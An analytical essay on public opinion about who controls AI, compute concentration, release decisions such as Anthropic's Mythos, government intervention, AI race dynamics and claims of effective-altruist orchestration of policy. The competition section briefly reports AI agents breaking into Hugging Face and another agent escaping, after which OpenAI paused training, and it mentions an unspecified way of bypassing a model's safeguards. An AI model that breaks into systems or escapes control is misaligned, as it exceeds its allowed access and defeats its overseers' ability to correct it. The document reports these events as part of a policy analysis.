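Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) is based on spoken answers from 1,087 US adults, which the firm recorded in March and April 2026, then transcribed and sorted. The first question was how they felt about AI. The largest group, 33%, had mixed feelings with concern, and the most common worries were a lack of regulation, job losses and misinformation. A few people remarked, unprompted, that even AI's builders didn't seem to be in control of it. This implies that nobody steers AI, which is almost the opposite of the belief that a small group does.

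Slingshot next asked people whether they had strong feelings about xAI, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir, Anthropic or Google. Most had little to say because they didn't know enough to tell the companies apart. Those with opinions talked about ethics, surveillance and whether companies put profit before the public good. People can think technology companies in general have too much power without knowing in detail which ones have it.

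Elon Musk, who owns xAI, provoked strong positive and negative feelings. But Slingshot asked about him by name, so those answers can't show how many people would have mentioned him unprompted. In one question, Slingshot quoted his warning that AI is an existential risk and asked whether people trusted him to manage that risk. Most didn't, and several pointed out on their own that he was building the technology he warned about.

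The least prompted evidence comes from the June 2026 Fox News poll, in which voters described AI in their own words and Fox News sorted the answers into categories. Of these voters, 14% called AI innovative or helpful, 14% called it a bad idea, 12% were cautious, and 10% were afraid or thought it dangerous. Threats to jobs came up in 5% of answers, and privacy and regulation in 2%. None of the reported categories concerned the power of companies or billionaires. A short answer leaves room for only one or two thoughts, so many of these voters may still have agreed that the companies were too powerful, even though it wasn't the first thing that came to mind.

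The subject comes up more often in longer conversations. In April 2026, YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask 1,184 American members of its panel up to 12 questions each. The interviewer adapted its questions to each person's answers, and software grouped the conversations into 13 themes. Everyday uses of AI came up in 63% of interviews, companies' responsibilities and trustworthiness in 32%, long-term existential risk in 20%, and governance, regulation and power in 19%.

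Even the 19% is a poor estimate of how many Americans worry about concentrated power. The theme also covers people who simply want better laws. The participants had chosen to chat with an AI system, so people who dislike AI were probably less likely to take part. The opening prompt also asked what they would say to "the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies". This made participants think of powerful companies from the start, so one might have expected a higher figure. One woman over 55, who believed in AI's value for medicine, said she didn't want "the likes of Elon Musk and Altman" (Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI) determining how her government should act.

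*Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), a short essay by a pollster who ran focus groups with young Americans for *The New York Times*, reports that participants worried AI was shifting power from workers like them to companies and employers. They were thinking less about who would control humanity's future than about whether an employer would still need to hire them. The essay gives no transcripts or numbers. Focus groups let people respond to each other, which can bring out their reasons but can also make them seem more united than they are.

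The Independent Center, which campaigns for political independents, held a focus group in March 2026 with 15 voters who belonged to neither party. According to the Center's *Independent Voters Are Telling Us the Truth About AI* (2026), they agreed almost unanimously that people in power were not making AI decisions with ordinary Americans in mind. Rochel, a 21-year-old from New York, feared both that "we will no longer be able to control it" and that "the elites" would be running it. Hillary, a business owner from Tennessee who uses AI heavily, thought that people in power would naturally manipulate algorithms for their own benefit.

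One participant came close to the belief in concealment. Mercedes, 29, said that AI felt meant less to help people than "to spy on us". Spying implies a hidden purpose, but she didn't say who was doing it or whether they were working together. Open data collection by companies would be enough to make someone feel that way. Fifteen people are too few to show how common such a view is. The question about "people in power" also invited criticism of elites, which the Center has a reason to publicise. It reports that nine of the 15 thought an independent representative in Washington would give them more of a voice on AI.

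### Talk of billionaires in Britain

British evidence is similar but more explicitly about class. *UK Compass* (2026), by the research groups Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, combines a survey with five online focus groups. YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults in late 2025, and the focus groups, each with 8 to 12 people, met for two hours in April 2026. In the survey, 68% said AI would mainly benefit "the wealthiest households and corporations", while 10% said it would benefit the working or middle class.

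The 68% figure measures who people think will gain, which is close to non-representation but different from who they think decides. A new railway might mainly enrich landowners along the route even though parliament chose where to build it. Still, many participants moved easily from who gains to who decides. Stephen, a retired man in the West Midlands, said that "the 1% control the 99%" and called it "divide and conquer". The second phrase suggests deliberate strategy, so his remark is one of the few that go beyond concentration towards coordination.

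Some participants described regulatory capture. Rory, who works in the National Health Service, said that the Labour government's position on AI "was written by the tech industry that they're regulating". Nita, a civil servant, said that people from the leading AI companies and a few think tanks funded by those companies filled the government's advisory bodies. Nita's account describes a kind of coordination, but someone could check its claims about appointments and funding. It is also an insider's view, and most of the public has never seen an advisory body at work.

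*UK Compass* states that focus group participants said "unprompted, in every room" that the rich would gain. That seems too strong, since one of its own examples, Mira's "Not us. Just the billionaires", answered a question about who would benefit. The lead author moderated the groups and analysed the transcripts, and the report advises campaigners to focus on the power of billionaires. None of this means that participants were insincere, but it is a reason to give the survey more weight than the claim that the belief was unprompted.

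The project's summary site, *UK AI Compass*, reports that 63.5% of people wanted to rein in the unchecked power of the US technology billionaires behind AI. Support was 90% among Green voters, 73% among Labour voters, 55% among voters for the right-wing party Reform UK and 47% among Conservatives. The word "unchecked" accounts for some of this support, since unchecked power is hard to defend. But supporters of every party got the same wording, so it can't easily explain the range from 47% to 90%. Parts of the left and the populist right in Britain share a hostility to technology billionaires, but it isn't universal.

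Citizens' panels, whose members study a subject before giving their opinions, could show whether people still hold these views after a closer look at the evidence. However, *UK Compass* notes that these panels tend to attract people who are already inclined to take part, and that they can deepen cynicism if governments ignore the results. Feeling that they have a say matters a great deal for people's trust. A 2024 survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found a 47-point gap in trust between people who felt they had a say and people who didn't.

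### Comparing the public with influential people in AI

Most of this research measures whether people *feel* unrepresented, but *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) tested whether influential people in AI share the public's priorities. It compared 330 Americans with the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the most influential figures in AI, which included company founders, researchers, artists and policymakers.

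The researchers took the influential figures' hopes and fears from their interviews with *Time*. They recruited 330 participants online to match the US population by age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning. Participants wrote down their own hopes and fears, then read some of the influential figures' views. Each participant then saw ten random pairs drawn from 20 of those figures' hopes and 20 of their fears, and chose which item in each pair they would rather spend money on. The researchers combined the choices into a single ranking of the public's priorities.

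They then calculated a misalignment score for each group of influential people:

misalignment = Σ (importance × rank) / Σ importance

Importance is how often members of the group mentioned a hope or fear. Rank is its position on the public's list, from 0 at the top to 1 at the bottom. Suppose a group mentioned curing disease three times and exploring space once, and the public ranked curing disease at 0.1 and exploring space at 0.9. The score would be (3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9) / 4, or 0.3. A score of 0 would mean complete agreement with the public, 0.5 no relationship and 1 complete disagreement.

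The priorities of influential people under 38 were closest to the public's, followed by those of academics and people who were not billionaires. Older figures were furthest away, and billionaires and people working in Silicon Valley also tended to be less aligned with the public. This gives some support to the feeling that the richest people in AI have different priorities from everyone else. But a shared background didn't guarantee shared priorities, as influential women and people of colour were poorly aligned with the women and people of colour among the participants.

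Only 11 people on the list were billionaires, so the study can't support strong conclusions about them. *Time*'s reporters also tailored each interview to the person's work, so a founder whose company monitors forests would naturally talk about forests, even if she cared more about jobs. Moreira and colleagues suggest that influential figures emphasise regulation "seemingly to deflect attention" from making money, but a comparison of stated hopes and fears can't reveal motives.

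The comments participants wrote before seeing anyone else's views are more useful here. Job loss was by far the most common theme, with 144 mentions. Exploitation by corporations and governments appeared only as part of a broader theme about irresponsible uses of AI, which had 66 mentions and also included crime, surveillance and environmental damage.

### Who people name

When people talk about who controls AI, they mostly refer to groups, such as billionaires, elites, companies or "the 1%". When they name individuals, they mention Musk most often, partly because interviewers bring him up, and Altman occasionally. Some name specific companies. Niamh, a freelance writer in Edinburgh, told the British researchers that the returns would go to "three companies and their shareholders", and listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

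Fame explains much of the belief that a few people decide AI's course. In March 2026, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey asked 2,187 registered voters which companies on a list they had heard of (*What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, 2026).

| Company | Had heard of it |
|---|---|
| Google | 96% |
| Amazon | 96% |
| OpenAI | 74% |
| Nvidia | 54% |
| Anthropic | 47% |
| DeepSeek | 42% |
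| xAI | 15% |
| Moros (invented by the researchers) | 1.8% |

Very few people claimed to know the invented company, so the other answers are probably honest. But recognising a name on a list is easier than recalling it, so even fewer people would name Anthropic or xAI unprompted. Only 15% had heard of xAI, although its owner, Elon Musk, is one of the most famous people in the world. People who blame him for the direction of AI are therefore often doing so without having heard of xAI.

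Effective altruism doesn't appear in the published themes or remarks from the Slingshot, YouGov and Independent Center research, and none of the British participants who spoke about billionaires and capture blamed it. Nita's complaint about advisers and think tanks follows the same pattern as many accusations against effective altruists, but she says the AI companies provide the money. Several of Slingshot's respondents praised Anthropic, the leading AI company with the closest ties to effective altruism, for its position on military and surveillance uses of AI. Slingshot's summary doesn't suggest that anyone connected the company with the movement.

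The silence about effective altruism is fairly good evidence that the public doesn't commonly use it to explain who controls AI, though some people may still do so. These organisations published summaries and selected quotations, which could leave out a view held by 1% of Slingshot's respondents, or about 11 people. No interviewer asked about effective altruism directly, and people who knew of it may have had no reason to mention it. The silence also doesn't bear on whether the orchestration claim is true, since a network of donors and advisers could have shaped AI policy without most people hearing of it.

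## How far a few companies and people do decide

Many people think that a few companies hold too much power. Whether they are right about AI depends partly on what steering AI means. It can mean choosing what gets built and released, deciding what everyone else discusses, or blocking what others want. In a hospital, for example, the surgeons may choose which operations to offer, the director may decide which problems reach the board, and an insurer may refuse to pay, so all three affect patients' treatment without any one of them controlling it.

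### The cost of building the strongest models

Few organisations train the strongest models, partly because doing so takes a very large number of specialised chips. According to Clawdbytes (2026), which summarises an analysis by Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That is more than any university could afford and more than most governments would spend.

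Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips and, separately, who uses them.

| Group | Share of the world's AI computing power, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71% (owned) |
| All Chinese companies | Just over 5% (owned) |
| OpenAI | 10–15% (used) |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta | Probably under half (used) |

The five big owners' share has risen since early 2024, when it was 63%. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI rents mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. A cloud company could therefore hurt a developer by refusing to renew its contract, although it would lose a huge customer. Google both supplies Anthropic and competes with it.

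Ownership of chips is more concentrated than their use. Organisations other than the five best-resourced developers probably used more than half of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Much of that may have gone to running ordinary services, so it doesn't follow that dozens of other companies could have trained a rival to ChatGPT.

The developers' share could also grow quickly. Clawdbytes describes a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples. Their combined share would then grow by a third each year:

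share after *n* years = share today × (4/3)ⁿ

A combined share of 19% would double in about two and a half years and reach 80% in five. But somebody would have to pay for the chips. Epoch AI also notes that once the top developers use most of the chip supply, their use can't grow much faster than chip production.

### Who decides on a release

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before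 attackers found them.

Anthropic decided which banks, software firms and public authorities got a head start in defending themselves, and nobody outside the company had to approve its list. Even the European Commission, the European Union's executive, had to reach an agreement with Anthropic to use the model, and it confirmed that agreement only on 1 June, according to PPC Land. The decision may well have been a good one, but a single private company made it for a great many people.

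That power lasted about a month. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched the model's capabilities by early May. Anthropic had predicted that such capabilities would soon spread. It could choose who got them first, but it couldn't stop other companies from developing them.

The US government then showed that it could overrule a company's decision to release a model. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the company saw no way to comply except by switching both models off for everyone. Officials had learned of a technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards.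 Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and would also work on rival models, which the government had not restricted. The department withdrew the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Semafor reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users. By mid-July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) was describing a shift of power from technology giants to the government.

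The government's formal role is modest. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June encourages developers to give officials early access to new models but disclaims any intention to create a mandatory licence, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Officials finalised the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. That seems fair if companies feel unable to refuse, and they have good reason to volunteer access after Anthropic switched off its best models in June.

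The government's intervention weakens the claim that companies alone decide what to release, but it does much less to weaken the claim that a few people decide. If a handful of officials apply unpublished rules to a handful of firms, power has moved from one small group to another, although voters can at least remove the president. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the big companies have read the rules and open-source developers were largely left out. The plan exempts lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*), which gives smaller developers some relief from a review they had little say in designing.

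### What the leaders of AI companies say

Some of the people who hold this power say they shouldn't. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with so few companies and people making decisions about AI. When the interviewer asked who had elected him and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one," according to Fortune's report. In February 2026 he said the concentration of power had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*).

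In a January essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei also ranked AI companies like his own as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. He argued that they control large data centres, know best how to use their models and have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could try to brainwash.

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that either "a small handful of companies" will control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralised way. He prefers the second and wants democratic processes to settle the key decisions about AI.

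These statements are good evidence that the leaders believe they make important decisions, since they are describing their own work, but weaker evidence that they want to give up that power. Expressing unease in public can make an executive look responsible, and it supports calls for regulation that large firms could afford more easily than small ones. Amodei says warning about risks is against Anthropic's commercial interest. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, accuses the company of seeking regulatory capture through "fear-mongering".

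For more than three years, OpenAI's leaders have endorsed public control of AI in principle while continuing to make most of the decisions themselves. In 2023 OpenAI called for the world's public to decide democratically on the limits and default behaviour of AI systems, but admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. In November 2026 Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and again gave no mechanism.

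### Setting what people discuss

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) is the most detailed study of how the AI industry shaped early debate in Washington. It covers six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped short passages of testimony into themes.

The study draws on two theorists of power. Steven Lukes examined how people can exercise power by shaping what others think is in their own interest. Langdon Winner studied how a belief in progress can keep people from looking at a technology's harms. Winner's example is a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed with public money. It eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs, and when an organisation representing farm workers sued, many people dismissed the critics as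 opponents of technology.

Leach found three recurring ideas in the hearings: that AI would bring tremendous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies were building it in line with American values. William Dally, chief scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Altman described two options for OpenAI, releasing its technology gradually or building a very powerful system in secret and then releasing it all at once. He did not include the option of not building it. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush.

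These quotations show that senators and industry witnesses shared an assumption, but not that the senators got it from the witnesses. Senator Booker spoke of the genie in the first hearing, and Dally did so in the third. Blumenthal dismissed the idea of a pause in the second hearing. The senators may have picked up the assumption from Altman, from the news or from their own experience of regulating the internet. Leach also gives quotations to illustrate the themes but doesn't count how often each side raised them.

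It is also unclear how far the industry dominated the witness list. Leach describes ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives but elsewhere counts 21 witnesses, which would make the industry's share a little under half. Two of the others, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio (whom Leach classes partly with the industry), had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months. The idea of a pause therefore did reach the senators, and Blumenthal mentioned it himself. The belief in inevitability seems to have influenced them more subtly, by making a pause look pointless rather than by keeping it off the agenda.

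Leach sees a contradiction in the industry's case, because witnesses presented AI as both unstoppable and so fragile that heavy regulation would stall it. The two claims could both be true if American rules slowed American companies and AI advanced in China instead. The argument from inevitability would then depend on how close foreign competitors are, which is a question of fact.

By 2026, a single announcement from an AI company could change what the government discussed. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, the process that led to the federal review framework began with Anthropic's announcement about Mythos in April. Until then, the administration had been dismantling President Biden's safety rules. But Anthropic didn't control what followed. It had said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a clear legal process, but two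 months later it received a directive with no detailed explanation. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe the company.

The heads of the three leading companies have also proposed their own regulators. A July edition of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the plans, which all appeared within about five weeks:

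- Amodei wants a federal agency, like the one that oversees aviation, that could block a model's release from its first day.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants a standards body that the industry would pay for and the government would oversee. Its reviews would start as voluntary and could become compulsory.
- Altman wants an international forum led by the United States, which would certify countries and companies and use access to models and markets to make them comply.

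The three men's plans would all have outsiders test the strongest models before release, but they differ on who should have the final say. Legislators who start from these plans will be choosing among options that the regulated firms wrote.

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman also proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. So far the proposal is only an attempt to set the agenda. They don't specify in the post where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

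### Blocking what others want

AI companies can sometimes stop or weaken a rule. Trump was due to sign a broader version of the June order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that the delay reportedly followed calls from Sacks and technology industry leaders. If the report is right, a few calls delayed and probably softened a national policy. But the president may already have had doubts, and he did sign an order twelve days later. Companies and their executives also spend money on lobbying and elections, and Brockman is a major donor to a political group that favours the industry (Fortune, 2026).

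A company can also refuse a customer, but Anthropic could not stop the government from punishing it for doing so. It would not let the Pentagon use its models "for any lawful purpose", because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Kahn, Trump ordered federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models, and in March the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using them on government work. Anthropic is challenging that label in court.

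People outside the companies can block them, but mostly after the fact or in one place at a time. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that inadequate safeguards had led to the company's AI agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and several states have passed laws that apply to the largest developers. Lawsuits can make carelessness expensive, but courts usually rule long after a model has reached users.

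Residents who oppose a data centre can act before anyone builds it. One refusal may only send the developer to the next county, but if many counties refuse, the whole industry gets its computing power later and pays more for it. Local opponents could therefore slow AI development, though they would still have no say in how companies use the chips they already have.

Open-weight models also limit the companies. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and nobody can recall the copies. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach "today's frontier" and become widely available. Many of the strongest open models come from China, and some American firms depend on them. Axios reports that the Little Tech Association, which represents smaller technology companies, urged the United States not to ban access to Chinese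 open models. A leading company can keep a capability scarce only until somebody publishes a model that has it too, but users of open models have to wait until then.

### Whether competition means that nobody steers

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including Amodei and other senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The Decoder points out that the statement doesn't call for a pause.

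Some people go further and argue that nobody is steering AI at all. They say company leaders have no real choice under that pressure, because any company that stopped would be overtaken. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem using a standard model from game theory. In a version with two companies, each can slow down or race. The first number in each cell shows how good the result is for company A, and the second shows how good it is for company B.

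| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B slows down (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. Each company gains by breaking a promise to slow down, so somebody has to enforce the agreement.

The numbers change if the companies are frightened enough. Suppose each thinks that racing alone is so dangerous that it is worth only 2.5. Each would then rather slow down if it were confident that the other would too, and they would mainly need a way to check that both were doing so. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. If every leading company felt that way, a plan with no enforcer might work, but it won't if some say this while still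 preferring to race when others slow down.

Events in 2026 suggest a single company has more freedom than the argument implies. OpenAI paused model training in July after the Hugging Face break-in. It says that in September, after another agent escaped, it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". It was still one of the leading companies afterwards, so a company can evidently survive a short pause, though these cases don't show whether it could survive a year-long one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company could responsibly keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

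Competition also affects some decisions much more than others. It puts heavy pressure on companies to work fast, but it didn't determine who could use Mythos in April or which terms Anthropic would accept from the Pentagon. People who say they can't slow down may be right and still be responsible for decisions like these.

A small group can have power over AI's course that none of its members has alone. Suppose three companies are level and the next strongest developer is eight months behind. If one of the three stops, the other two pass it within weeks and AI development hardly slows. If all three stop, they can delay the most advanced AI by about eight months, or longer if the fourth developer joins them or depends on copying their work. The smaller their lead over everyone else, the shorter the delay they can cause, which is why Chinese models matter so much to this argument.

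Governments could extend the delay by enforcing an agreement and bringing in other countries. They could also prevent one, and Trump has rejected a slowdown. By the end of November 2026, the leading companies had signed statements and published proposals but had not agreed on a limit, so nobody had tested how much power they have when they act together.

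## The claim that effective altruists orchestrated AI policy

Some critics accuse effective altruists of using donors' money to push AI policy in the direction they want. They think this group, though less visible, has done more to shape the rules than the company leaders and government officials who make many of the important decisions about AI. The critics include AI ethics researchers, venture capitalists, left-wing writers and Pentagon officials, and they disagree about what the effective altruists are trying to achieve.

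### The accusations of 2023

In June 2023, Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, made an early version of the argument in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed an idea that economists use to explain Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol in the 1920s. "Baptists" sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society, while "bootleggers" profited from selling it illegally. He argued that AI's Baptists sincerely fear that machines will kill everyone, and that its bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from rules that protect a few approved companies from start-ups and open-source developers.

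Andreessen thought that the bootleggers usually win. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act. Congress passed it after the 2008 financial crisis to rein in banks that were "too big to fail", but the same banks then grew much larger. He also suspected that some Baptists were bootleggers in disguise, because universities, think tanks and campaign groups employed them. "They are paid to be doomers," he wrote. The example he linked to for universities is a poor fit. In notes on the essay, the writer Alan Jacobs points out that it is a Stanford project that found many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern.

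Four months later a Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, turned attention to effective altruism. Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, with much of the money going through a non-profit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. She also thought that licences for advanced AI would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the fears of extinction "speculative science fiction".

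The same article brought the suspicion of secrecy into the debate. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that paying the fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing them, and Horizon's director said that the programme didn't pursue particular policies. Within days, Lazzaro (2023) presented Skaggs's inference as fact, writing in a *Fortune* newsletter that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence".

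In *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies*, the finance and politics blog Naked Capitalism claimed that promoters of AI were creating a panic so that only large incumbents could develop it. The blog argued that computing power was getting cheaper, and that small firms or even customers would otherwise take the incumbents' business. This explanation came from one unnamed "surveillance state insider".

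### How US officials took up the claim

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Vance also suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors, which was Andreessen's argument about bootleggers.

That November, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed the public's distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" centred on effective altruists, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). Sacks relied on the work of the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk and traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors. She called this a top-down movement, "not a grassroots" one. Matthew Adelstein,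 a student who writes about effective altruism, answered that the groups on her map shared a language but not necessarily a plan.

*Fortune*'s headline for Roytburg's article mentions a "plot" to "brainwash" the public. The phrases the article quotes from Sacks, such as "propaganda money", allege a paid publicity campaign, though not necessarily a secret one.

A quarrel over military use of Anthropic's models made the accusations harsher in 2026. In February Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of having a "God complex", Lazarus (2026) reports. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained that effective altruists used "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military, according to Forlini.

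The campaign peaked in September, after leaders of several AI companies had called for slower development. Trump told the head of the chipmaker Nvidia that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". Scribner reports that he also compared the fears to "Russiagate" and to his own impeachments. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) recounts that on 16 September an account linked to the Pentagon added that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

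In his quoted remarks, Trump does not name anyone as the inventor of the alleged hoax. In a memo that circulated in the White House the following week, a political adviser to Trump from outside the government blamed effective altruism, writing that it had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families". Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, add that the memo lists Amodei among the people who built the network. Amodei denies being a member.

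### Whose interests the network serves

The accusers give at least three different answers to the question of what the network is for.

| Version | What the network promotes | Who argues it |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | Rules that protect the leading AI companies from smaller rivals | Andreessen and Naked Capitalism; Raji warned of the same effect |
| Ideology | The movement's own beliefs about extinction, future people and digital minds | Michael and the author of the White House memo |
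| Slowdown | Slower AI development in the United States | Wang and Sacks |

Most supporters of the slowdown version argue that China would benefit, whatever effective altruists intend. Few say outright that effective altruists want China to win.

The industry and slowdown versions imply opposite outcomes for the leading AI companies. A licensing law that kept start-ups out would make OpenAI and Anthropic richer, and they could then build faster. A law that slowed American AI would hurt them badly, since their businesses depend on it. Andreessen's parable could combine the two versions, because in it sincere believers demand restrictions and companies use the resulting law to protect themselves from competition. But the believers and the companies want different things and the believers lose, which doesn't fit the idea that one network planned the outcome.

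Sacks has accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators, and groups linked to effective altruism of pushing rules that could handicap the country. Both accusations could be true of different people, but that would mean there were two campaigns instead of one.

Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz among the backers of Leading the Future, a political network at the forefront of the campaign against AI laws. This is evidence against the industry version of the claim, because Brockman would have little reason to help pay for that campaign if strict laws benefited OpenAI. But he may only dislike particular bills, or disagree with colleagues who have asked for regulation.

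The accusers also disagree about whether the network tried to influence the public. In October 2023 Naked Capitalism's writer had seen little popular talk of killer AI, and guessed that the industry was too sure of its hold on Washington to bother with mass messaging. Two years later Sacks described a campaign aimed at the public. Bypassing public opinion is a different accusation from manufacturing it, although the network could have changed its methods in between.

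At most one of these versions may be right, and the contradictions don't show which. Because the versions conflict, evidence for one can't simply be added to evidence for another. For example, a document showing that Open Philanthropy wanted AI to stop would support Wang's version and undermine Naked Capitalism's.

### The opposite criticism

Other critics complain that effective altruists do too little to restrain AI companies. In November 2026, Williams objected in the online magazine AI Frontiers that the movement is too close to the companies and "too open to handing the future to AI". He wants humanists to take the lead instead. In *Suicidal Compassion*, published in the same magazine in September, Hendrycks (2026) warned that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful AIs.

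The philosopher Émile Torres holds a similar view from the left. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and worries that its stock-market listing will send billions of dollars to the movement. In 2023, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the label TESCREAL for effective altruism and six related movements, including transhumanism and longtermism. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the philosophy because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build.

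These critics don't side with the Pentagon either. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 wrote "The enemy of my enemy is not my friend" when Anthropic and the military fell out.

Trump's officials and Williams could both be describing real people. Some effective altruists build models at Anthropic, while others lobby for laws that would slow Anthropic down. A movement without a leader can do both at once, but it is harder to explain why an organisation steering policy towards a single end would fund both.

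### Six premises

The full orchestration claim combines six premises. Different evidence would confirm or refute each one, and ordinary advocacy also meets several of them.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it | Does ordinary advocacy meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A funded network exists | Grant records that lead back to a few donors | Many unrelated donors | Yes |
| It placed people where officials make policy | Staff lists, and duties that include AI policy | Fellows who work on other subjects, or who got their posts without the network's help | Often |
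| It acted in concert | Messages that agree a plan and assign tasks | Grantees who fight each other over the same bill | Often, within a coalition |
| It concealed this | False statements or hidden donors | Public pages that name the donors and staff | Sometimes |
| Policy would otherwise have been different | Drafts that changed on the network's advice | Similar laws in places where the network was absent | Only when it succeeds |
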